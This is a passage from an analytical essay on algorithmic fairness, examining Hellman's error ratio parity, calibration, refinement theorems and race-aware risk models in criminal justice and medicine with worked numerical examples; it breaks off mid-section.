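Airport screeners accept many false positives because a needless search is a minor harm and a missed terrorist may kill people. Criminal courts accept many false negatives because imprisoning an innocent person is a grave harm. Hellman observes that an institution can express such a choice through a rule of type A, which sets a level of confidence, such as "convict if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt," or a rule of type B, which sets a ratio between the two kinds of error, such as Blackstone's ten to one.

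Suppose that juries could convict white defendants only beyond a reasonable doubt, but could convict black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Everyone would recognize this as racial discrimination. Juries would be applying different standards of proof to the two groups, but Hellman argues that they would equally be applying different rules for balancing errors, since only white defendants would get the benefit of Blackstone's ratio. If so, different error ratios look like a sign that an institution is applying different rules.

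The threshold formula explains why the two types of rule seem interchangeable. If eleven defendants each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty, they are exactly on Blackstone's threshold. Acquitting all of them would, on average, free ten guilty people and spare one innocent person. For people right at the threshold, then, the level of confidence determines how many guilty people are freed for each innocent person spared, and vice versa.

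In Broward County, false positives outnumbered false negatives for black defendants, and the reverse was true for white defendants. Hellman thinks ProPublica's story caused such anger because the score appeared to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen." Judges and designers would be doing this if they thought missing a reoffender was worse than detaining someone needlessly when the defendant was black, and thought the opposite when the defendant was white.

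### Counts and rates

Hellman defines the ratio in two ways. When she introduces error ratio parity, she divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate. When she discusses Blackstone or exam grades, she compares the numbers of mistakes. The results differ:

| | False positives ÷ false negatives | False positive rate ÷ false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Blues | 0.23 | 0.14 |
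| Black defendants | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| White defendants | 0.76 | 0.49 |

The two versions are related through the base rate, p:

**FPR ÷ FNR = (false positives ÷ false negatives) × p/(1 − p)**

The last factor varies with the base rate, so an algorithm that makes both kinds of mistake cannot satisfy both versions of error ratio parity when base rates differ. The version with counts fits Hellman's argument better, because Blackstone compared numbers of people, ten to one, rather than percentages. Hedden points out that Berk and colleagues had proposed a measure based on counts, which they called "treatment equality."

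### One threshold, two ratios

The weakness in the argument is that the two types of rule are equivalent only for people at the threshold, and an error ratio describes everyone. Imagine a calibrated score that sorts defendants into two levels of risk, .7 and .2, and a court that detains anyone above .5. Each group has 100 members. If the outcomes match the scores exactly, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
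|---|---|---|
| People at risk .7, detained | 60 | 20 |
| People at risk .2, released | 40 | 80 |
| Would reoffend, detained | 42 | 14 |
| Would not reoffend, detained (false positives) | 18 | 6 |
| Would reoffend, released (false negatives) | 8 | 16 |
| Would not reoffend, released | 32 | 64 |

The ratio of false positives to false negatives is 18 to 8 in group A and 6 to 16 in group B, or 2.25 against .375. Using error rates instead of counts widens the gap to 2.25 against .16. Yet the court applied the same threshold to everyone, and a given score meant the same thing in both groups. In each group, 30% of detainees would not have reoffended, and 20% of those released would reoffend. The As have more false positives only because more of them are at high risk, and fewer false negatives because fewer are at low risk.

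To bring group A's ratio of counts down to .375, the court would have to release about 27 of the 60 As whose risk is .7, while still detaining every B with the same risk. That would lower the share of correct decisions for group A from 74% to 63%. To match group B's ratio of rates, the court would have to release about 40 of those 60 As. Both policies violate Hellman's own principle, because they hold equally risky people to different standards.

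Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raised this problem for comparisons of error rates generally. In Hedden's summary of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), they hold that a fair algorithm must treat marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious black person it flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person. Error rates cannot test this because they also depend on how many people in each group are far from the threshold, a difficulty statisticians call infra-marginality.

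The example is not unusual. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that a calibrated model must have unequal error rates for groups with different base rates if the ratio of one group to the other rises with the score. The example meets that condition because there are half as many As as Bs at the lower risk and three times as many at the higher.

Hellman accepts the objection and cites Corbett-Davies and Goel for it. She imagines police officers who arrest the first hundred people they meet on the street. A court applying the usual standard of proof would free far more than ten of them for each person it convicted, because there is no reason to think that most of them did anything. Blackstone's ratio therefore applies to people with the same amount of evidence against them, not to everyone who comes before a court. She concludes that a lack of error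 ratio parity does not make an algorithm unfair. In a footnote she admits that "error" is an awkward word to apply to a forecast. The 18 As who were detained and would not have reoffended had a score of .7, which already implied that three in ten people with that score would not reoffend.

The ratio of false positives to false negatives can differ between groups for innocent reasons even when their base rates are equal. Hedden describes two rooms of 20 people. Each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for any coin above .5. In room A, 12 coins have a chance of .75 and 8 a chance of .125. In room B, 10 coins have a chance of .6 and 10 a chance of .4. If the coins land as their labels imply, ten come up heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm makes 3 false positives and 1 false negative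 in room A, and 4 of each in room B. Nobody in either room has reason to complain, because the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B only because room B has more coins that are hard to predict.

### What an unequal ratio is evidence of

An unequal ratio can therefore have at least four causes: different thresholds, a score that exaggerates one group's risk, different base rates, and a difference in how many cases are close to the threshold. Only the first two mean that equally risky people get different treatment. Equal ratios don't guarantee fairness either, since the court that released 27 high-risk As would achieve them by using two standards. An auditor who can see the scores should check the thresholds and the calibration directly.

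Hellman assumes that the ratio usually differs between groups because their base rates do. She argues that a difference in the ratio creates a duty to investigate the base rates when the group with more false positives has suffered discrimination, because the records may be wrong, for instance if police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones. Even accurate records may also reflect earlier injustice, and decisions based on them could make it worse. Neither concern applies to the Greens and Blues, whose rates of disease have no such history.

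Anyone can see a difference in base rates without calculating error ratios, but Hellman argues that the ratio shows how the difference affects people, and so how much depends on the data being right. Better data costs money, and a county has more reason to pay for it if a flaw in the records would send many people to jail needlessly. This is plausible, but it makes the ratio more a measure of the stakes than a sign that something has gone wrong. It is also an imperfect measure, because it is calculated from the same records whose accuracy is in doubt. If police miss many white reoffenders, some of the white defendants counted as false positives did reoffend, and the true imbalance is larger than the recorded one. As a remedy, Hellman would rather make the algorithm more accurate than force the ratios to match.

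In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2023) arrive at a similar measure from a theory about attitudes. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people from different groups, not on the outcomes those groups receive. They draw on the economist Gary Becker's work on labor market discrimination and on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who described resentment as a response to people who fail to show goodwill. On their account, an official's attitude to mistakes determines the threshold for detention. Someone who is less troubled by jailing an innocent black defendant than an innocent white one will detain black defendants on weaker evidence.

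The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts can overturn. Their theory explains what would be wrong with using two thresholds better than Hellman's comparison of rules does, because it identifies the fault as a lack of concern. But it doesn't make the ratio a more reliable sign of that fault. In the example with groups A and B, the ratios differ by a factor of six even though the court cares equally about everyone.

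### Does a calibrated score mean the same thing for everyone?

Hedden and Hellman agree more than their opposed conclusions suggest. Both think that unequal error ratios can be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. Both reject predictive parity as a requirement. In Hedden's rooms, a prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B, even though the algorithm is faultless.

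Hellman and Hedden disagree about calibration. Hellman treats it as roughly the same property as predictive parity, and so as a matter of belief. Of the eleven statistical measures of fairness Hedden considers, calibration is the only one that always holds in his coin example, because the algorithm's score is always the coin's true chance. He also argues that if a score of 70% corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, relying on it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and Castro argues that it is not even necessary. Castro objects that both calibration and equal false positive rates capture only formal fairness, the impartial application of rules, and that a rule can be applied impartially and still wrong a group.

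Hedden's method is sound within limits, since one fair algorithm that violates a measure is enough to show that fairness does not always require that measure. He grants that his rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and influence both how people behave and what appears in their records. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his critics agree that the measures are not necessary for every system but argue that some may be necessary for systems in wide use today. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts calibration, the measure that Hedden keeps. He argues that people do not ordinarily think a hiring process is biased merely because it is not calibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

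In 2025, Hu objected to the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu points out that each person belongs to many groups, and that calibration for one pair of groups does not ensure calibration for the others. Suppose that the 60 members of group A with a score of .7 are 30 women and 30 men, and that 27 of the women and 15 of the men would reoffend. The score is right for the 60 people as a whole, since 42 of them would reoffend, but the rate is 90% among the women and 50% among the men. A designer could correct this and then find a similar gap between older and younger women, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

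Hedden could limit his condition to the relevant groups, such as races and sexes, for which designers could often calibrate a score, but he would then need a moral reason for choosing those groups. He can't appeal to the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, because a score calibrated by race can still mean something different for people who differ in other ways. Even if Hu's argument is right, calibration can still be used to check whether a score exaggerates one group's risk, which is the fault in Long's example of the score of 8.

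### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Long mainly argues against requiring equal false positive rates. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are correct 80% of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 should have been As, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 should have been As. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

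Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If she had been slightly harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 75% were correct, the false positive rate there would still be only 15%, but Filbert would be better off in section 2. Long concludes that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness.

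Long's argument depends on whether Filbert keeps the same paper when he imagines changing sections. If he does, his chances stay the same. If he knows only that his paper will deserve an A, and not how it will look to the teacher, section 1 is much safer. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, identify conditions under which error rate balance is equivalent to "envy freeness," which concerns whether people would prefer someone else's treatment to their own. Long keeps the paper fixed, which is reasonable because being in section 2 did not affect what Filbert wrote. But a black defendant who wonders how he would have fared as a white man cannot assume that he would have had the same arrest record, if police watched his neighborhood more closely because its residents were black. Long's argument is therefore much stronger for discussion sections than for races, though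 it does show that any unfairness arises before the score.

His example also shows that the two versions of Hellman's measure can give different results. In each section the teacher gives as many undeserved As as undeserved Bs, 2 of each in section 1 and 4 of each in section 2. The ratio of error counts is therefore 1 in both sections, but the ratio of error rates is .5 in section 1 and 2 in section 2. The teacher has done nothing wrong, but she fails error ratio parity under Hellman's official definition, which uses rates. She satisfies the version that uses counts, which is the one that fits Hellman's reasoning.

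Long adds that equalizing false positive rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. If a city gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, a false positive would benefit the person who received it. Black residents would again have the higher false positive rate, and the city could equalize the rates only by requiring a higher risk score from black residents than from white ones. Long accepts that separate thresholds may sometimes be justified. Jail before trial may do more damage to black defendants and their communities, for example, which could justify requiring stronger evidence before detaining them. But the justification would be the greater harm, whatever the error rates were. He also allows that unequal rates can be a sign of unfairness elsewhere and a reason to examine the process, which is close to the role Hellman gives her ratio.

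### Hellman and Huq on benefits to other people

Hellman's comparison covers only people who receive a score. By her account, the legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks this is too narrow. Victims of violent crime are often of the same race as the offender, so detaining dangerous black defendants may protect other black people. Huq would therefore ask whether a risk tool helps a racial minority as a whole more than it harms them, including people the tool never scores, and whether it reduces or worsens racial inequality in society.

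Hellman replies with a variation on the exam that reuses the numbers from the disease test. Most well-prepared men now get Cs, while nearly all well-prepared women get As. Suppose that many jobs still go mainly to one sex, and that men are on average less prepared for skilled work. The men who unfairly received Cs are then weaker competitors, so unprepared men who never took the exam find jobs more easily. Hellman thinks this obviously does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. She says that a benefit to other members of a group matters morally but cannot cancel unfairness to the members who were scored.

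The example supports that claim but is not a close match for Huq's case. The unprepared men benefit directly from the mistakes, and an exam is not meant to help them. A risk tool is meant mainly to protect possible victims, and that protection comes from detaining people who would have committed crimes, not from detaining others by mistake. A defendant jailed because of a false positive can still object that his detention protected nobody. Huq's question bears on whether a county should use the tool at all, but a tool could pass his test and still treat black defendants worse than white ones.

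Long raises another problem with letting benefits to others influence the threshold. If the interests of third parties count, a court might detain irritating people more readily, since fewer people would miss them. To avoid this, a court could count effects on others only if those people belong to the defendant's own group, an approach Long attributes to Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser. This would include the benefits Huq has in mind, but the evidence needed to jail a black defendant could then depend on how much other black people stood to gain.

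## Whether better prediction reduces unfair errors

Hellman considers two remedies when unequal error ratios point to unfairness. One, which she takes from the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, is to make the mistakes less harmful. Mayson argues that a higher false positive rate for black defendants would matter less if a high risk score brought support and opportunities instead of jail. Hellman agrees, but she expects this reform to be hard to achieve in the courts, and lenders and employers would each need a different version. The other remedy is to make fewer mistakes, which Hellman calls the most promising way to make algorithms fairer.

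Hellman's argument begins with the conflict between predictive parity and error rate balance, which arises when the groups have different base rates and the test is imperfect. A designer can rarely change the base rates but can often improve the test. Hellman concludes that greater accuracy will reduce both the number of errors and "the divergence in error rate ratios between groups."

A more accurate test makes fewer errors overall by definition, although it may make more errors about one group. The claim about ratios needs a separate argument. The two conditions imply that a perfect test would end the conflict, but not that every smaller improvement in accuracy would reduce it.

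### Four versions of the disease test

In Hellman's own example, the effect of better prediction on fairness depends heavily on which errors disappear. The table compares her test with three more accurate ones. The error ratios use counts of mistakes, not rates.

| Version of the test | Overall accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates | Greens' error ratio | Blues' error ratio |
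|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's test | 73.5% | .51 | .49 | 3.3 | .23 |
| Half as many errors of every kind | 87% | .25 | .24 | 3.3 | .23 |
| No false positives among Blues | 76% | .59 | .49 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Half as many false positives among Greens and false negatives among Blues | 84% | .21 | .20 | 1.7 | .45 |

Halving every error halves the gaps in error rates but leaves each group's error ratio unchanged, because both numbers in the ratio fall by half. Ratios calculated from error rates don't change either. Removing the Blues' five false positives also raises accuracy, but it widens the gap in false positive rates and moves the error ratios further apart. Only the last version has all the effects Hellman expects, because it removes the errors that are most common in each group.

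Chouldechova's equation leads to a similar result. When both groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the Greens' false positive rate is 3.2 times the Blues', a multiple that depends only on the base rates. With a false negative rate of .09, raising the predictive value from .75 to .90 shrinks the gap between the groups' false positive rates from .40 to .13 but leaves the multiple unchanged. Because the false negative rates are equal, the Greens' error ratio, calculated from rates, is also 3.2 times the Blues'. Greater accuracy cannot change that multiple unless the test stops making false positives altogether.

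The gaps in error rates do have to become small eventually. A group's false positives cannot outnumber all its errors, and neither can its false negatives, so if p is the group's base rate:

**FPR ≤ (1 − accuracy)/(1 − p)**

**FNR ≤ (1 − accuracy)/p**

Once the test is more than 83% accurate for both Greens and Blues, these limits guarantee that both gaps are smaller than in Hellman's original test. At 98% accuracy, neither gap can exceed .06. No such limit applies to error ratios. Suppose a test made only two mistakes, a false positive among the hundred Greens and a false negative among the hundred Blues. It would be 99% accurate for each group, but the two groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives would be at opposite extremes.

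### Refining a score

To support her claim, Hellman cites *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, by the computer scientists Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019). The paper studies a particular kind of improvement, called refinement, rather than accuracy in general.

One of their examples shows why they need the distinction. A lender can choose between two calibrated scores for the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The first gives 60% of applicants a chance of one in three and the other 40% a chance of three in four. The second gives 25% of applicants no chance and the other 75% a chance of two in three. If the lender predicted repayment whenever the chance was above one half, the first score would be right 70% of the time and the second 75%. But if a loan is worth making only when the chance of repayment is at least 70%, the first score identifies 40% of applicants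 as good prospects and the second identifies nobody. The second score is more accurate because it picks out some certain defaulters, but it does not pick out the applicants most likely to repay.

A refinement adds information without losing any. Call the old score z and the new score z′, both calibrated. The new score refines the old one if, for every value v:

**average of z′ among people with z = v is equal to v**

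A hospital that has no test and knows only the base rates would score every Green at .66 and every Blue at .38. These scores are calibrated but don't distinguish the sick from the healthy within either group. Hellman's test divides the Greens into 80 people with a risk of .75 and 20 with a risk of .30, so their average risk is still .66. It divides the Blues into 21 people with a risk of .76 and 79 with a risk of .28, so their average is still .38. The test therefore refines the original scores in both groups.

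With a cutoff of .5, the original scores would classify every Green as sick and every Blue as healthy. These classifications would be correct 64% of the time, with a false positive rate of 100% for Greens and zero for Blues. Hellman's test raises accuracy to 73.5% and halves the gap between these rates, and a perfect test would eliminate it. Improving the test in this way therefore increases both accuracy and equality.

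The improvement has to occur within each group. Garg and colleagues give an example of a score that refines another for the whole population but loses all of the old score's information about one group. They also describe a way to combine two calibrated scores without such a loss. The designer sorts people by their pair of scores and gives everyone with the same pair, as their new score, the rate at which the outcome occurs among them. This requires enough people with each pair to estimate the rate reliably.

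### What the theorems guarantee

Garg and colleagues first consider a decision maker who selects a fixed share of each group, starting with the people who have the highest scores. If the new score refines the old one within each group, a decision maker using the new score selects at least as many people who have the trait as before and no more who lack it, so the positive predictive value is at least as high.

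Their main theorem allows the share to vary. A lender may want to maximize profit while limiting the gap between groups, minimize the gap while earning at least a certain profit, maximize the benefit to a disadvantaged group, or combine these aims with weights. The gap can be in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. For each aim, the best policy with a refined score is at least as good as the best policy with the old one.

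The theorem is about the best available policy, not about what happens if the lender adopts the new score and keeps the old cutoff. Suppose the hospital gives a second test to the 21 Blues who tested positive, and it correctly identifies the 5 who are healthy. The new scores refine the old ones for the Blues and leave the Greens' scores unchanged, which the theorem permits. If the cutoff is .5 for everyone, this is the third version of the test in the table, and the gap in false positive rates widens to .59.

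The hospital could bring the gap back to .51 by also classifying as positive about 7 of the 79 Blues who tested negative. On average, 2 of them would be sick and 5 healthy. The false positive rates would be the same as before the second test, and the hospital would find 2 more sick Blues, so it would be better off, as the theorem implies. But it would treat some Blues with a 28% risk while leaving Greens with a 30% risk untreated.

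A policy like this needs a separate threshold for each group, which the theorem allows. Hellman thinks American courts would probably strike down separate thresholds based on race. The guarantee she relies on therefore depends partly on a method she believes is unlawful, and does not cover a court that must use one threshold for everyone.

The theorem also does not cover Hellman's error ratio. However, Garg and colleagues point out that someone with a refined score can always reproduce decisions based on the old one, adding some randomness if necessary. A court could therefore keep its old error ratios with the new score, so the smallest gap between ratios it could achieve without making worse decisions overall would be no larger than before. But the court does not have to use the new score that way, and few people would want it to ignore what it knows about some defendants to keep its error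 ratios the same.

The authors also conclude that refinement reduces the "cost of fairness," which they measure by comparing the best fair policy with what a decision maker could achieve using the best possible predictions and no fairness rule. Since that benchmark never changes, the cost falls whenever the fair policy improves. A more common method is to compare policies with and without the rule using the same predictions. By that method, refinement can raise the cost. Demographic parity reduces the accuracy of a perfect test slightly more than that of Hellman's test, although the perfect test is still much more accurate with the rule than Hellman's is without it.

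In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Reich and Vijaykumar prove that designers can construct calibrated scores that give equal error rates with a single cutoff for everyone, instead of separate thresholds. The alternative disease test, which has error rates of 26.5% in both groups, is an example. A positive result means a risk of .84 for Greens and .63 for Blues, and a negative result means a risk of .41 for Greens and .18 for Blues. If the hospital uses these four numbers as scores, they are calibrated, and a cutoff of .5 gives equal error rates. This does not contradict Chouldechova, because positive results still have different predictive values for the two groups. But the scores must take group membership into account, so the legal question is now about the score instead of the threshold.

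### Finding the cause of a gap

Before Garg and colleagues published their theorems, most research on making predictions fairer concerned ways to constrain models. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argued that designers should first find out why a model works less well for one group, because the remedy may be better data. They divide a group's expected error into three parts:

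- noise: the error that remains under the best possible rule for the available inputs
- bias: the extra error that arises because the chosen type of model cannot capture the pattern, even with unlimited data
- variance: the extra error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample and would have turned out differently with another

If N, B and V are these parts and the subscripts stand for the two groups, the gap in expected error is:

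**gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|**

A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and more examples, especially from the group with few records, can reduce a difference in variance. Reducing a difference in noise requires new facts about each person. In the example of the Reds and Blues, where the test was more reliable for the Reds, the whole gap came from noise, so testing a million more people in the same way would not have narrowed it. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a designer without new information can close the gap only by increasing bias or variance, which in that example meant making the Reds' results worse.

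To estimate what more examples would achieve, they retrain a model on samples of different sizes and fit a curve for each group:

**expected error = αn⁻ᵝ + δ**

Here n is the number of examples from the group, and α, β and δ are constants estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that more examples cannot remove. If β is .5, ten times as many examples reduce the first term by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues decide which new facts to collect by looking for clusters of similar people in which the model does much worse for one group.

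Chen and colleagues applied these methods to predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and ratings in book reviews. Accuracy in predicting deaths among cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups. They concluded that collecting more data can often reduce such gaps without reducing accuracy. Smith and colleagues' simulations of property taxes support the same strategy. But Chen and colleagues set aside the problem of biased labels. If police fail to record offenses by one group, more records of the same kind will only make the model better at predicting the flawed records.

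### Adding facts to a simulated risk model

Di Bello and Gong (2023) test Hellman's claim more directly with a simulation in *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*. They created an artificial population of two groups, in which 20 attributes completely determined whether each person had an outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. The same rule applied to everyone, but 8 of the attributes were distributed differently in the two groups, so the groups had different base rates.

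They then trained a series of models to predict the outcome, starting with no attributes and adding one at a time until the model used all 20. They compared training sets of 100,000 and 100 people, and tested some models in which 6 of the attributes were wrong. They measured accuracy by squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, which they coded as 0 or 1.

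With the large training set and the correct attributes, adding an attribute tended to make the model more accurate and bring the groups' positive predictive values closer together. Error rate balance behaved "erratically." It was perfect when the model had no information and when it had complete information, but in between, a new attribute sometimes narrowed the gaps in error rates and sometimes widened them.

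Even the direction of the gaps could change. When the models used only the 12 attributes that had the same distribution in both groups, the group with the higher base rate had a smaller percentage of false positives and a larger percentage of false negatives than the other group, the opposite of the pattern in COMPAS. Such models flag about the same share of each group, and in the group with the higher base rate they miss many people whose outcome depends on attributes the models do not use.

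These results count against Hellman's wording but do not contradict Garg and colleagues. Di Bello and Gong did not use group membership in their models, so nothing ensured that each new score was calibrated within each group. They also did not adjust the thresholds to minimize the gaps.

Di Bello and Gong conclude that error rate balance deserves little weight as a measure of fairness, while predictive parity usually improves with more information. The first conclusion is too quick, because a measure can matter even if it does not improve steadily, just as a patient's pain matters even if it sometimes gets worse during a successful treatment. Predictive parity also does not always improve with accuracy. Halving every error rate in Hellman's disease test raises the positive predictive value from 75% to 86% for Greens and from 76% to 92% for Blues, which widens the gap from about one point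 to five.

Di Bello and Gong also warn that real data limit how much a model can learn. Each new fact makes a description fit fewer people, so there are fewer similar cases to learn from. Twenty yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a million kinds of people, and most counties do not have records on a million defendants. A model can make up for this by assuming that each fact has a similar effect on everyone, but then it may be wrong about people for whom the effect differs. In the simulation, the model with all 20 attributes made perfect predictions only with the large training set.

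In another version, the attributes determined only the probability of the outcome, and chance determined whether it occurred. Accuracy and both measures of fairness worsened, and even the complete model left gaps between the groups. Di Bello and Gong suggest that designers should then try to approach the smallest gaps that good information allows, instead of insisting on no gaps at all. But outside a simulation, nobody knows how small those gaps are. Garg and colleagues note that it is impossible to prove from data that one group is inherently harder to predict, although finding a more informative score can prove that the current one is not the best possible.

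### The version of the claim that survives

Hellman is right that better prediction can make errors both fewer and more equal, and very high accuracy guarantees small gaps in error rates. But she is wrong to imply that any gain in accuracy will bring the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives closer together. If the Greens have the higher ratio, it falls only if their false positives decrease by a larger percentage than their false negatives. The Blues' ratio rises only if their false negatives decrease by the larger percentage. A designer who wants to reduce the disparity has to check which mistakes a better model would remove.

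If designers gain information about both groups and lose none, they can still choose a policy that is at least as good as before by whatever standard of accuracy and fairness they set, though they may not choose it. This seriously challenges the idea of a fixed trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since much of the apparent loss of accuracy from pursuing fairness may come from knowing too little about one group.

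### Who bears the cost of extra data

Chen and colleagues argue that institutions can make decisions fairer by investing in data instead of giving up accuracy, and that this investment is often worthwhile when the stakes are high. An institution may pay for the data, but collecting it also burdens the people studied. Di Bello and Gong's reasons for not collecting every fact that might help include time, money and intrusion into people's privacy.

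These burdens may fall mainly on the group that the better model is meant to help. If a hospital misses too many sick Blues, it has most to gain from asking Blues for more blood samples and longer medical histories. Di Bello and Gong oppose collecting more data only about selected groups because this could increase surveillance of people who are already marginalized. They also acknowledge that a model may need more facts about one group to predict equally well for both. A designer may therefore have to choose between making the model equally accurate for both groups and intruding on them equally.

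Patients can usually refuse a test, and most have an interest in an accurate diagnosis, but a defendant may have little choice about answering questions, and his answers may keep him in jail. By definition, refinement keeps the average at .4 among people who previously scored .4, so if new information lowers some of their scores, it must raise others. With a threshold of .5, some who would have gone home may now go to jail. If the score is calibrated, they are more likely to reoffend than their old score indicated, but three or four in ten of those with a new score of .65 would not have done so.

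Better information can also reduce the total benefits a group receives. Imagine 100 applicants who each have a 70% chance of repaying a loan, and a bank that lends to anyone above 65%. All of them get loans. If the bank learns that half have a 90% chance and the other half 50%, only 50 get loans. The bank loses less money, and some of the people it turns down avoid a debt they could not repay, but about 25 of them would have repaid. Garg and colleagues warn that refinement can reduce the number of loans to a minority group even under demographic parity, because the bank could satisfy that requirement by lending less to everyone. They recommend that policymakers who want to increase lending to a group directly set a minimum for that lending.

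Collecting data on outcomes can be harmful too. A bank learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so to learn more about a group it has mostly turned away, it must make some loans that fail. Garg and colleagues leave open how to gather such information without damaging the prospects of the people it comes from. The bank could forgive the debts and keep the defaults off borrowers' credit records. Otherwise, the first borrowers would be harmed to make decisions about later borrowers more accurate.

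## Using race inside a model, and what US law allows

Collecting new facts can be costly and intrusive, but institutions often leave out facts they already have, such as a person's race or sex. Hellman thinks models should sometimes use them. Some facts predict an outcome better for one group than for another, and a model that includes a person's group can weigh those facts properly. Most designers leave race out because they believe the law requires it. Hellman argues that American law forbids some uses of race in a model but may allow its use for this purpose.

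### The same fact can mean different things

Hellman takes three examples from other researchers. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that housing stability might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. They report that designers commonly drop such factors from their models, and they think this makes racial disparities worse.

Sharad Goel and his co-authors propose one statistical model for black defendants and another for white defendants, because a drug arrest may be a weaker sign of future crime for a black defendant. A court may want to know whether a defendant has sold drugs, but it usually knows only about arrests and convictions. Police who watch black neighborhoods closely will arrest people there whom they would have overlooked elsewhere.

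In the last example, from Joshua Kroll and co-authors, a social network looks for fake profiles by checking for unusual names. Most of its users have European names, which come from a fairly small stock, so a name nobody else has is suspicious. But some Native American cultures value unique names, and a model that doesn't account for this will wrongly flag many of their members.

Some invented numbers for the drug-arrest example show how using race can improve a model's predictions. Suppose a court knows only whether each defendant has a past drug arrest, and detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 35%.

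| | 100 white defendants | 100 black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Past drug arrest | 20, of whom 12 would reoffend (60%) | 50, of whom 15 would reoffend (30%) |
| No drug arrest | 80, of whom 16 would reoffend (20%) | 50, of whom 10 would reoffend (20%) |

A model that doesn't use race pools the two groups. Of the 70 people with a drug arrest, 27 would reoffend, or 39%, so the court detains all 70. The court's decisions are correct for 76% of white defendants and 55% of black defendants, with false positive rates of 11% and 47%. A model that uses race estimates the risk for black defendants with a drug arrest at 30%, so the court releases them. Accuracy for black defendants rises to 75%, and nothing changes for white defendants.

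The court no longer detains any black defendant by mistake, but it now releases all 25 who would reoffend, up from 10. The gap in false negative rates grows from 17 percentage points to 43. The earlier finding that greater accuracy can make some error rates less equal therefore also applies to race-aware models.

### Tracks and thresholds

Hellman describes this method as putting the groups on different tracks. Race determines which facts count, or how much they count, but the threshold is the same for everyone. She contrasts this with using separate thresholds, which she expects courts to strike down. An example would be treating white defendants as high risk at a score of 6 or above and black defendants at 8 or above.

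In the drug-arrest example, both methods can produce the same decisions. The court could keep the model that ignores race, which gives everyone with a drug arrest a risk of 39%, and raise the threshold for black defendants to 40%. The same 50 people would go home, but the court's reasons would differ. With tracks, the court holds everyone to the same standard and uses race to estimate their risk more accurately, whereas with separate thresholds it treats two people with the same estimated risk differently. Hellman's legal argument succeeds only if judges care about this difference.

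### Family history and cancer

Medical researchers have studied race-aware models more closely than criminologists have, partly because doctors have long used them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined family history of colorectal cancer. People whose relatives had the disease are more likely to develop it themselves, but doctors have recorded family histories less reliably for black patients, who may not know their relatives' diagnoses or may never have been asked. The same recorded history can therefore mean different things for black patients and for others.

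The study followed 77,836 black and white adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States with no history of colorectal cancer. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with the disease (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know. Yet a slightly higher share of black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% compared with 1.3%).

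Zink and colleagues built two models from the same facts, such as age, sex, family history, past screening and smoking. The first left out race, while the second included it and could give family history a different weight for each racial group. In the first model, a known family history raised the predicted odds of cancer by 26% for everyone. In the second, it raised them by 80% for white participants and by only 2% for black participants, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

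Including race barely improved the model's ranking of patients. The researchers measured this by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who develops cancer than to a random person who doesn't, which is .5 for random scores. Including race raised this chance from .606 to .613 overall and from .608 to .611 among black participants. It had a larger effect on who would be screened. The model without race underestimated black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. If doctors screened the half of patients with the highest scores, black patients would make up 66% of those screened under that model and 74% under the model that included race.

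Zink and colleagues did not check the reported histories against relatives' medical records, so their explanation is an inference. The pattern persisted when they accounted for income, education and insurance, which makes the explanation more plausible, though they accept that other causes may contribute.

### How often race changes a medical decision

A model can become much better calibrated without changing many decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues took three risk models that doctors already used, all of which included race (*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, 2025). They made a race-blind version of each by averaging its predictions across racial groups, giving more weight to groups that were more common among people with the same other characteristics. They then compared the two versions' recommendations for representative samples of American adults.

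They counted the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it as one unit of benefit. They then subtracted the costs of treating and screening people.

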